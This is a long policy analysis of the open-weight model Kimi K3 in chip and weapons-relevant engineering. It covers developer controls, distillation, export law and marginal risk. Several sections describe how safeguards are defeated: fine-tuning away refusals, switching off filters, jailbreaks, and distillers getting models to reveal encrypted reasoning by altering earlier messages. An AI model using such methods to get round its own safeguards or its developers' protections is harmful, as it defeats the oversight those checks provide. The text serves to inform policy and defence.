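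Few companies have the special alloys, precise furnaces and inspection equipment needed to make a jet engine blade, so manufacturing limits who can turn a blade design into a product, much as it does for advanced chips. Simple mechanical parts and circuit boards present fewer obstacles, so whether a user could turn an open-weight model's design into a working product would depend mainly on the model's ability and the user's judgement.

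### Four users compared

The same download of Kimi K3 is much more useful to some people than to others. The table assumes that each user wants to make a chip and complies with the model's licence.

| User | Weights | Hardware | Tools and data | Expertise | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with a laptop | Free | Can't run K3, can pay a host | Free tools, open PDKs | Main barrier | Small chips on old processes |
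| University laboratory with a confidential PDK | Free | Main barrier: needs approved servers | Already has them | Mostly has it | Prototypes, if the factory agrees |
| Start-up renting accelerators | Free | About $90 an hour | Needs licences, a PDK and permission to use it on rented servers | Has to hire it | Main barrier: cost |
| State design bureau barred from advanced factories | Free | Harder to buy, but possible | Foreign suppliers may refuse | Has it | Main barrier: access |

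The student can pay a host a few hundred dollars to run K3 instead of downloading it, and a Tiny Tapeout tile costs less than many textbooks. The result will probably be a small chip, but the student will have trouble telling in advance whether it will work, and a good teacher would help more than a larger computer.

Published weights make the biggest practical difference to the university laboratory. Its confidentiality agreement bars it from using the PDK with cloud models, but its staff can check the results and its researchers can get places on shared runs. It still has to pay for suitable servers or use a smaller model.

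The start-up can easily afford the model. For the price of a $10 million mask set at 7 nanometres, it could rent K3's smallest practical set-up continuously for more than 12 years. A shared run gets it a prototype to show investors, and an older process might let it sell a product without raising $10 million. K3 could reduce the number of engineers the start-up needs, but would save it little on masks.

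The state design bureau gains a model that no developer can withdraw, which matters if closed-model companies refuse to serve the bureau. The bureau still cannot turn an advanced design into chips without a domestic factory capable of making them, or a front company that gets past a foreign foundry's checks. But many weapons and communication systems use chips from older processes. If the bureau's own country can make those chips, foreign foundries cannot block production, and K3 could help the bureau's engineers design them faster.

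## What developers control before and after publishing weights

EDA vendors and factories can refuse a user no matter which model produced the design, but a model's developer gives up much of its own power to refuse users when it publishes the weights.

### What a closed developer can do

A developer that keeps its weights private can require users to identify themselves. Anthropic now requires a government-issued identity document from some Claude users, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, although Anthropic has not specified which uses trigger the check. Moonshot could require the same from customers of its own API, but not from people who download its weights or use another host.

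The developer can also train the model to refuse some requests and add filters that screen prompts and answers. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download. The filters are separate programs, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can switch them off.

Watching for patterns of misuse is especially valuable in engineering because it is hard to judge intent from a single request. A question about a small radar could come from a car-parts company, but fifty questions from one account about radars, fins and rocket motors could suggest missile work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes a chapter on conventional weapons. Anthropic used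 the cases to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities where it thought this appropriate. Nobody knows how many cases it missed, but Moonshot can't see any misuse on private copies of K3.

Suspending accounts gives even a closed developer only limited control. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic bans an account in such a network, a new one replaces it. A user whom Moonshot suspends can get the same model from another company that hosts it, without using a false name.

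The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for everyone at once. After outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that the fix only works for those who adopt it. If K3 tended to omit a circuit's protection against static electricity, a company with its own copy could keep producing the faulty designs for years.

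Finally, a closed developer can withdraw its model. OpenAI can't withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

Buytaert (2026), founder of the free website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that open weights distribute control among several parties and do not eliminate it. In this view, a repository can check the files it distributes, and a company that builds the model into a product decides which data and tools an agent can reach and when a person must approve its actions. This describes ordinary business use well. An engineering firm can require a signature before its agent sends a layout to a factory, whichever model it uses. But a malicious user can build their own system and set its permissions without involving any of these parties.

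### What irreversibility means

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because the developer cannot recall or disable the copies. A developer that keeps the weights closed can still publish them later.

If Moonshot and every other host stopped offering K3, most users would lose access, because few can afford to run it themselves. People with a copy and enough hardware would keep it. Private weights can also be stolen, and a developer can't recall those either.

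The asymmetry makes waiting valuable when a developer is unsure what its model can do. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages for this reason. According to Tse and colleagues, whose account was co-written by Z.ai staff, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then more users got access, including through an API, and Z.ai published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Z.ai could have stopped at any stage before publishing the weights. Releasing a model this way delays access for legitimate users.

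Irreversibility also benefits engineers. A laboratory with its own copy of K3 can repeat a design run years later on the same weights, while the developer of a closed model may replace it halfway through a project.

### Safeguards that are meant to last

Trained refusals are the only developer safeguard that still applies when someone runs the model privately, and fine-tuning can weaken them. Tse and colleagues report that training on harmless data sometimes erodes a model's refusals, so a company that fine-tunes K3 on its old circuits may unintentionally make it less cautious. Other people remove safeguards deliberately. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of published text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, which people can use without special skill.

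Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems in this area, covering the choice of training data, resistance to tampering, tests of what a model can do after tampering, release in stages, and methods for tracing copies and their descendants. Tracing can help identify which published model an altered one came from, but it does not stop anyone from using the altered model. Of these measures, only better training data and tamper resistance could limit what someone who already has the weights can do with them.

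Researchers have made little progress so far in making models resistant to tampering. They have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, or to train them so that later fine-tuning has less effect. Researchers who propose these methods often report that a model withstands thousands of hostile training examples or more. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

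Casper and colleagues warn that even a defence that survived thousands of steps might add only minutes of computing and tens of dollars to an attack. The cost would be much higher for a model as large as K3, which helps more against individuals than against organisations that can afford the servers. One of those organisations could then share the altered model with everybody else.

Filtering the training data has produced better results. Fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge a model never had, so an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning. In biology, researchers have greatly reduced what models know about dangerous topics by removing the relevant documents before training. One filtering system used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. However, OpenAI researchers found that an attempt at filtering for gpt-oss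 was ineffective, and developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why some succeed.

### Why filtering is harder for engineering

The studies that Casper and colleagues review suggest that filtering lasts best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and works less well on a niche topic. This is a problem for engineering because the mathematics of feedback that keeps a delivery drone level also steers a missile. If a developer removed only documents about missiles, that mathematics would remain, but removing feedback altogether would produce a model that could not design the drone, or even the voltage regulators and phase-locked loops in Yoshioka's tests.

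Casper and colleagues name hacking as an unsolved case of this kind, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Most engineering probably poses the same problem. Some weapons knowledge, such as the details of nuclear warheads, is more separate from civilian engineering, but filtering it out would do nothing about the many kinds of military equipment that use ordinary electronics.

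Agents pose a further problem for filtering because they can look up the missing information. In one of the biology studies, a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Engineering agents routinely read documents, as Micius-Flash did when it wrote its CAD extension. A filtered model might still be worse at finding the right document or noticing what is missing from it, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

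Another proposal is to teach the model false information about dangerous procedures. In engineering, this could easily harm innocent users. False information about how a radar receiver behaves would also end up in designs for cars, and engineers relying on the model would have no warning.

### A dangerous discovery one month after release

Suppose a developer learns, a month after release, that its model can design a circuit that helps a missile find its target, which no earlier model could do. The developer's options depend heavily on whether it has published the weights.

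| Aim | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who has used the ability | Search its records, as far as it kept them | Search the records of its own service only |
| Prevent new designs | Filter requests, restrict the model to verified customers or withdraw it | Do the same on its own service and ask other hosts to follow |
| Repair the model | Replace it for all customers | Publish a new version and ask people to switch |
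| Warn others | Fix the problem first, then announce it | Announce a problem that still exists in every copy |
| Recover designs already made | Not possible | Not possible |

The closed developer is in a much better position, but it would probably still have to limit a whole class of circuit design to customers it had checked, because filters are poor at telling military circuits from civilian ones. Some legitimate engineers would then lose a tool they were using.

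Open-weight developers can't prevent deliberate misuse by handling flaws the way software projects handle security holes. When someone privately reports a flaw in Drupal, Buytaert explains, its security team keeps the report secret while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. This works because the owners want their sites to be safe. Someone who wants the missile circuit has no reason to install a version of the model that refuses to design it, and would learn from a public warning what to ask for.

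Hosts would be the most useful to contact. If they all agreed to block such requests, casual users would have nowhere to send them. A missile programme can afford its own servers, however, so blocking works best against the people least likely to build the circuit. Tse and colleagues recommend turning to everyone else who can still act after such a discovery. For a chip, that includes the factory, if the circuit needs an advanced process and the authorities can tell the factory what to look for. If the circuit works on an FPGA, there may be no one else who can intervene.

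The developer can also hold back its next model. This does not protect anyone from the model already published, but the developer still fully controls that decision.

### Copying a closed model through its answers

A closed developer's controls cover only its own model. A competitor can copy some of that model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the Micius-Flash team used a form of distillation to merge four specialist models into one.

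To distil someone else's model, a developer sends it many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The American think tank CNAS (2026) explains that the developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. Chip design seems well suited to this because a developer could request thousands of circuits, simulate them and train only on those that pass.

When a new model copies an ability from another developer's model, it doesn't also copy that developer's safeguards. If the new model's weights are then made public, people can use the ability without the identity checks and monitoring that once applied to it.

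### The allegations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of open-weight models of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot's requests focused on reasoning, coding, tool use and computer vision, and later ones were attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says it linked these requests to the company by matching technical data to the public profiles of its senior staff.

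The accusations grew after K3 came out. On 8 September, several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). Two days later, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

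Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of passing their own users' data to Claude during distillation, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). If that is true, a confidential file sent to one of those developers may also reach Anthropic, which should interest chip designers in particular.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the US agencies' allegations groundless, according to a report in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the US, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Earlier, in July, researchers told the South China Morning Post that evidence of distillation in K3 was lacking, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen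 (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The ministry is right that distillation is widespread. *The distillation panic*, in the AI newsletter Interconnects, notes that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic's allegation is different because the Chinese developers had published their weights, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes the conduct the American companies complain of as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. Sokhansanj of LawAI argues that it is harder to call it theft of trade secrets, since anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

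Public evidence makes it plausible that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but it is unclear how much Claude or GPT contributed to K3's performance. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 7 billion tokens, a tiny amount compared with the trillions used in a large model's initial training. Later training stages use far less text, so good examples could have a much larger effect there. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* expects a negligible effect from DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges but regards Moonshot's and MiniMax's use as much broader.

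### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could solve the problem of distillation (Semafor, *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026). The main technical response has been to protect the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI found that a smaller model learned more from the exact reasoning than from summaries of it (O’Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

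The API sends Claude's reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's program returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue. Distillers had found that they could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by altering earlier parts of the conversation. To prevent this, the API now returns an error if the earlier messages, instructions or tools have changed, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and, on several other models, accounts opened since 31 August. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it again.

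On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers collected 90 to 99% less data after the company introduced new methods. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. However, each company measured its own defences, and Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects.

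These restrictions also affect legitimate customers. Programs for long engineering runs often condense old messages to save space, as ChipOmni does, and those that do this with Claude may need changes. O'Shei objects that users also need the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong. A chip designer who wants to know why an agent moved a block can read all of K3's reasoning on a private server, but not all of Claude's.

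Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive by limiting accounts and hiding the model's reasoning, but these defences do not protect the finished work. A customer who pays for a circuit designed by Claude receives the circuit, and can simulate it and keep it as an example for training a competing model.

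## Export controls on models, design software and designs

Governments can restrict what companies send abroad, though neither they nor developers can recall published weights. The most important rules are American, because US companies design most of the leading accelerators and supply much of the world's EDA software.

### What counts as an export

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mainly cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items.

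Under the EAR, sending an item out of the United States is an export. The item can be a physical object, software or "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Emailing a chip layout from Arizona to Germany is therefore an export, just like posting the chip. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

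An export can also happen inside the United States. If a company there shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department's guidance doesn't count merely potential access as a release.

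Published technology and software are mostly outside the EAR. "Published" means available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting something on a public website is enough. This is why anyone can send LibreLane or the SKY130 files abroad without a licence. The same probably applies to Kimi K3's weights, because K3's licence lets anyone copy and share the files, although it puts conditions on large hosting companies.

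The government can narrow this exclusion. Since 2020, the exclusion has not covered files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame, even if they are already online. The ITAR's version is narrower. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, it covers only information that reaches the public through listed channels, such as bookshops, libraries or university research that is normally published.

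A rule on AI-assisted design can target five different things:

| Target | What the rule restricts | Effect on someone who already has K3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sending a model's files abroad | None |
| Hosted access | Letting foreigners use a model on the provider's servers | None |
| Design software | Supplying EDA software, updates and support | Serious if the design needs commercial tools |
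| The design | Sending a layout or other technical data abroad | The same as for a design made by hand |
| Computing hardware | Supplying accelerators, or access to them | Limits how many agents the user can run |

### The control on closed weights

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration put model weights on the US export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added them under a new entry, export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations and required a licence to send their weights to any country.

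The entry exempted open-weight models because BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. The entry also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since a foreign government has little reason to steal a model when it can download a better one. Each strong open-weight release could therefore remove some closed models from the control.

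The threshold would probably have missed a model like K3 even if Moonshot had kept the weights closed and the company were American. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

The largest training sets developers had described by 2025 contained around 40 trillion tokens. Later training on tasks such as coding adds more operations, but it would have to be several times larger than the initial training to reach the threshold. The threshold measures the computing used in training, and a mixture-of-experts model gets more ability from the same amount of computing than a dense model does.

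BIS never enforced the entry. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it told its officials not to enforce the rule and announced plans to rescind it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The entry, ECCN 4E091, stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it in the same rule that tightened the checks on chip designers, Morrison Foerster reports. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorised the entry, is still in force, so a future administration could introduce a similar control.

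### Controls on design software

EDA software is a more natural target for export controls because three companies dominate the market and their customers need regular updates. Since August 2022, BIS has required a licence for exports to China of software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on every side. TSMC uses them in its 2-nanometre process, so the control covers only the most advanced chips.

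In May 2025 BIS went much further, sending letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that required licences for EDA software bound for China. Cadence told investors that its letter, dated 23 May, applied to any transaction with a party in China or a Chinese military user elsewhere. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts. In early July the government lifted the restrictions as part of a trade agreement with China but left the narrower 2022 control in place.

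Six weeks was too short to show what a lasting ban would do. Chinese companies could probably have kept using much of the software they already had, but would have lost updates and support, and eventually their time-limited licences. They would also have had a strong reason to buy from Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean.

The government does prosecute violations. Later that July, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that used another name. Enforcement can come late, however, as the sales took place between 2015 and 2021.

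K3 does not let a designer avoid these controls for a 2-nanometre chip, because the designer still needs sign-off software that the factory accepts. The controls don't affect a simple chip designed with K3 and LibreLane, since both are public.

### The order against Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, then the company's newest models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied worldwide and included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

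Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said that its other models would stay available and that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern.

The worry was apparently jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised it. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

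Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. *Legal Considerations* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreigner. Chris McGuire pointed out on the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk that the same administration had stopped enforcing the earlier control on models.

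Commerce first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. On 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, it dropped the licence requirement, and Fable returned for international users the next day. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. That may have been one reason, but Commerce also got safeguards it wanted from Anthropic, so the episode doesn't show that the pressure failed.

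### Is using a model an export?

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless (2026) argues for the government's side that export law has always covered intangible technology as well as physical goods, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability it exists to govern. If a jailbreak could give foreigners powerful hacking abilities, the harm is much the same whether or not they have a copy of the weights.

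The Harvard Law Review essay finds the legal basis weak. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers, but never see the weights or source code. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and access to a hosted model looks similar.

Commerce could reply that distillation makes access a kind of release, since a user can train a copy of the model on its answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write, but not object code, which computers run, even though someone can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation should not make access a release.

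The letter's legal citations were also problematic. One rule it cited covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, and does not obviously justify cutting off a civilian in Canada. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled product. A detailed chip layout would fit this description much better than an answer about an everyday topic. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

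Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access is not a release. Commerce dropped the requirement a week later, which left Legion with no current restriction to challenge but didn't settle whether Commerce had the power to impose one. The government could therefore send another letter, and the company that received it would again have to choose between obeying within hours and challenging it in court.

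### Why no such order could switch off Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). It published them less than four weeks after Commerce lifted its order against Anthropic.

The order worked because one American company ran both models and could shut them down in an evening. A similar letter about K3 would go to Moonshot, a Beijing company with no reason to obey it. Even if Moonshot did obey, other hosts and private copies would keep working, and the US government could pressure only the American hosts.

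This difference comes partly from the developer's nationality and partly from the publication of the weights. Lutnick could not order the withdrawal of a closed Chinese model either, but Beijing could. An American developer that had published its weights could obey Lutnick's order but could not recall the copies. K3 is foreign and its weights are published, so Lutnick cannot order its developer to withdraw it, and no government can recall the copies.

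In June, an engineer in the middle of a long design run with Fable would have lost access to the model overnight, even in the United States. Foreign companies in particular now have to allow for the chance that the US government will cut off their access, which makes a weaker model on their own servers more attractive.

### One converter, two models

The US export control list covers 10-bit and 11-bit analogue-to-digital converters that take more than 600 million samples a second, because radar and electronic warfare need fast converters. The 11-bit converters Claude designed in Yoshioka's study take 5.12 million samples a second, which is far too slow to be covered. Suppose an engineer sets out to design an 11-bit converter that takes a billion samples a second.

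If the engineer is an American in Arizona who uses a hosted closed model, the model's answer is not an export, because it goes from an American company to an American in the United States. The prompts could be exports, however, if the engineer pastes in the employer's controlled design notes and the provider processes them abroad or lets foreign staff read them. The EAR make an exception for data with end-to-end encryption, but the provider of a hosted model has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it.

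Now suppose the engineer is Indian and works in Bengaluru. The model's answer might contain information necessary to develop the controlled converter. *AI Model Outputs* argues that such information counts as technology whether a person or a model wrote it. The article concludes that the AI company is most likely the exporter, because it decides who gets access. The company could face a civil penalty even if the engineer used a jailbreak, because civil liability doesn't require intent.

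The exclusion for published information would not necessarily protect the company. The model may have learned from public textbooks, but a new circuit it derives from them has not been published, and giving the design to one customer does not publish it.

The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers on several categories of military equipment, and an export expert judged the results. Without any jailbreak, every model produced, in at least one category, information that would probably be controlled under the ITAR. Nobody built anything from the answers, so some may have been wrong.

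A provider probably could not comply fully. Deciding whether a document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result may depend on the recipient's nationality, which users can lie about. A provider that refused every question about controlled subjects would be useless to much of the aerospace and chip industries.

Most of these export-control issues don't arise when K3 runs on a private server. The American engineer can download the weights and design the converter without exporting anything, provided no unauthorised foreign colleague has access to the files. The Indian engineer receives the design from a computer in Bengaluru, not from an American company, so there is no US exporter to hold responsible. India's own export controls could apply if the design later leaves the country.

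| Act | Hosted closed model | Downloaded K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | No general licence rule; an order like June's could stop it | Published, so no licence |
| Putting controlled notes into a prompt | May be an export to the provider's foreign staff or servers | No export if access stays with authorised people |
| Foreign engineer abroad receives the design | Probably an export by the AI company | No US exporter if the model runs locally |
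| US company emails the layout to a foreign factory | Export by the company | The same |
| US company ships the finished converters abroad | Export by the company | The same |

Export law works best in the last two rows, and it applies there in the same way whether the designer used Claude or K3 or drew the design by hand. The American engineer needs to check the control list before sending the layout abroad and may need a licence. Enforcement is harder with K3, however, because it can run on a private server whose records belong to the suspect. A closed provider may have months of prompts that it can give to investigators.

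The engineer's company could also get the design out of the country by posting it on a public website for anyone to copy, since it would then normally count as published and no longer be subject to the EAR. The company is unlikely to do this with a valuable product, but a hobbyist might. If the ITAR covers the converter, posting the design on a website would not be enough on its own.

### Chips as a limit on running models

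A user not covered by the law on models may still need American AI chips. Since November 2023, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China have needed a licence for advanced AI chips, even when the companies are located elsewhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this rule still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also loosened the policy by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China. This made sales of NVIDIA's H200 possible again, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains. Sixteen H200s are enough to run K3.

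Renting chips through the cloud was an even easier way around the controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China buys large volumes of advanced AI chips legally and uses the cloud to get around the controls. The November 2026 rule is meant to close the cloud route. Anyone exporting advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

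"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The smallest listed set-up for K3 on H100s uses 32 of them, about 4% of the limit. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends would be about 8% if they were H100s. The limit covers all of a data centre's customers from these countries together, and linked data centres count as one, so a site with many such customers could reach it quickly. But a Chinese design bureau that rents a few servers from a European data centre with few other such customers would not trigger the rule.

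The bureau could also use Huawei's Ascend chips, for which SGLang already has instructions. BIS warned in 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world risks breaking US export law. The warning is unlikely to deter a Chinese state laboratory, though it may deter a bank in Singapore.

Chip controls therefore do little to stop a determined organisation from running a published model. They can do more to limit how many agents it runs, and they can do the most to slow the training of new models, which takes thousands of accelerators for months. Much of their effect on open-weight models therefore comes before publication. If Moonshot has fewer chips, K3's successor may be weaker or arrive later for users in every country.

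### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a point that many users have to pass through and only a few suppliers operate.

For chip design, published weights fail this test because anyone can copy them. Hosted access is a chokepoint only for people who need a particular closed model or can't afford their own servers. Commercial EDA software and advanced factories are much better chokepoints because so few companies supply them. The design file is a poor chokepoint because anyone who has it can email it in seconds, though the law can still punish a company that gets caught.

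The opposite approach would be to restrict the publication of weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access alone pushes the risk into places that are harder to see and govern. It likens weights more to encryption software than to uranium centrifuges, because weights can be copied instantly. It therefore proposes moving controls to hardware, starting with voluntary pilot programmes for chips that can prove facts about how people use them.

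The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the long-term importance of chip controls is overstated. It would focus instead on the points where people access AI systems, through cloud services, APIs, identity checks and monitoring. This is sensible for closed models and for the many people who use K3 through a host, but it doesn't address private copies.

A more basic objection is that controls prompt the development of substitutes for what they restrict. An article in Lawfare calls the chip controls a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. It adds that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. An article in Just Security argues that American strategy still relies on chokepoints that no longer work as they used to.

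The gap has narrowed, but this doesn't show that chip controls failed, since Chinese developers might have caught up sooner with unlimited chips. The OpenRouter figures are even weaker evidence, because low prices could explain much of the growth. The House committee interprets the same situation the opposite way, attributing China's inferior chips, reliance on foreign cloud computing and lagging models to its weakness in chipmaking equipment. It wants Washington to make more use of that dependence.

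The objection about substitutes is more convincing for software than for factories. Programmers can improve open-source EDA tools anywhere, but a factory for advanced chips needs very precise machines from a few suppliers in several countries, and better design files don't produce those machines. An American rule therefore works much better when the Netherlands and Japan have similar ones.

Governments agree much less about controls on models. According to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, whether and how far multilateral export-control standards cover AI algorithms, training data and models is open to interpretation. A country acting alone to restrict a model would therefore mostly restrict its own companies. By contrast, a shared rule on lithography machines can slow the production of advanced chips, whichever model designs them.

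## Whether publishing weights adds risk

A rule against publishing weights can only prevent harm that publication would have caused. Suppose twenty groups a year try to build a guided weapon, and four would succeed without Kimi K3. If a fifth succeeds because it has K3, only that success is a reason not to release the model. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible.

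The idea entered AI policy through a December 2023 brief led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains that the researchers wanted policymakers to compare an open release with closed models and older technology such as web search, instead of asking only whether misuse was conceivable. They thought the evidence of added danger was limited and cautioned against blanket restrictions. The comparison is still the right one to make, but their finding is three years old, and no open-weight model of 2023 could have worked autonomously on a chip for 48 hours.

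### The argument step by step

Without K3, a small armed group that wants electronics to keep a home-made missile on course can buy a flight controller made for hobby drones, read textbooks on feedback control, try to hire an engineer, or ask a closed model, which may well answer. The group can therefore already get fairly far with ordinary electronics, but less far with anything specialised.

K3 trailed the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights, so its release added little ability that the group couldn't already get elsewhere. But the release let the group use that ability without an identity check or a monitored account, and Moonshot couldn't withdraw the model.

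K3's own refusals would probably not block circuit design work, even if nobody removed them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of another Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks where it had to develop an exploit as an agent, working through a long series of technical steps. The wording of circuit design requests is even less suspicious.

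The groups that gain most from a private copy have money but lack skilled staff. A state weapons programme can afford the servers but already employs engineers, while an untrained individual has to use a hosting company, which can see the prompts. That leaves fairly few groups, such as well-funded militias or companies under sanctions.

This group will grow as smaller models improve. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server was ten points behind the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single GPU was 23 points behind. In 2025, research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer GPUs catch up with the frontier within a year. If that continues, a gaming computer could run a model that matches K3 by the summer of 2027.

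Even with a finished design, the missile group still has to build the weapon. It can order circuit boards online, but it also needs propellant, an airframe and somewhere to test them, and K3 can supply none of these. How much harm the release causes depends on whether the electronics were what held the group back.

The last step is to subtract the harm that the same release helps defenders prevent. An air-defence engineer can also use K3, but a better design protects nobody until someone builds and installs it.

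### How much evidence there is for each harm

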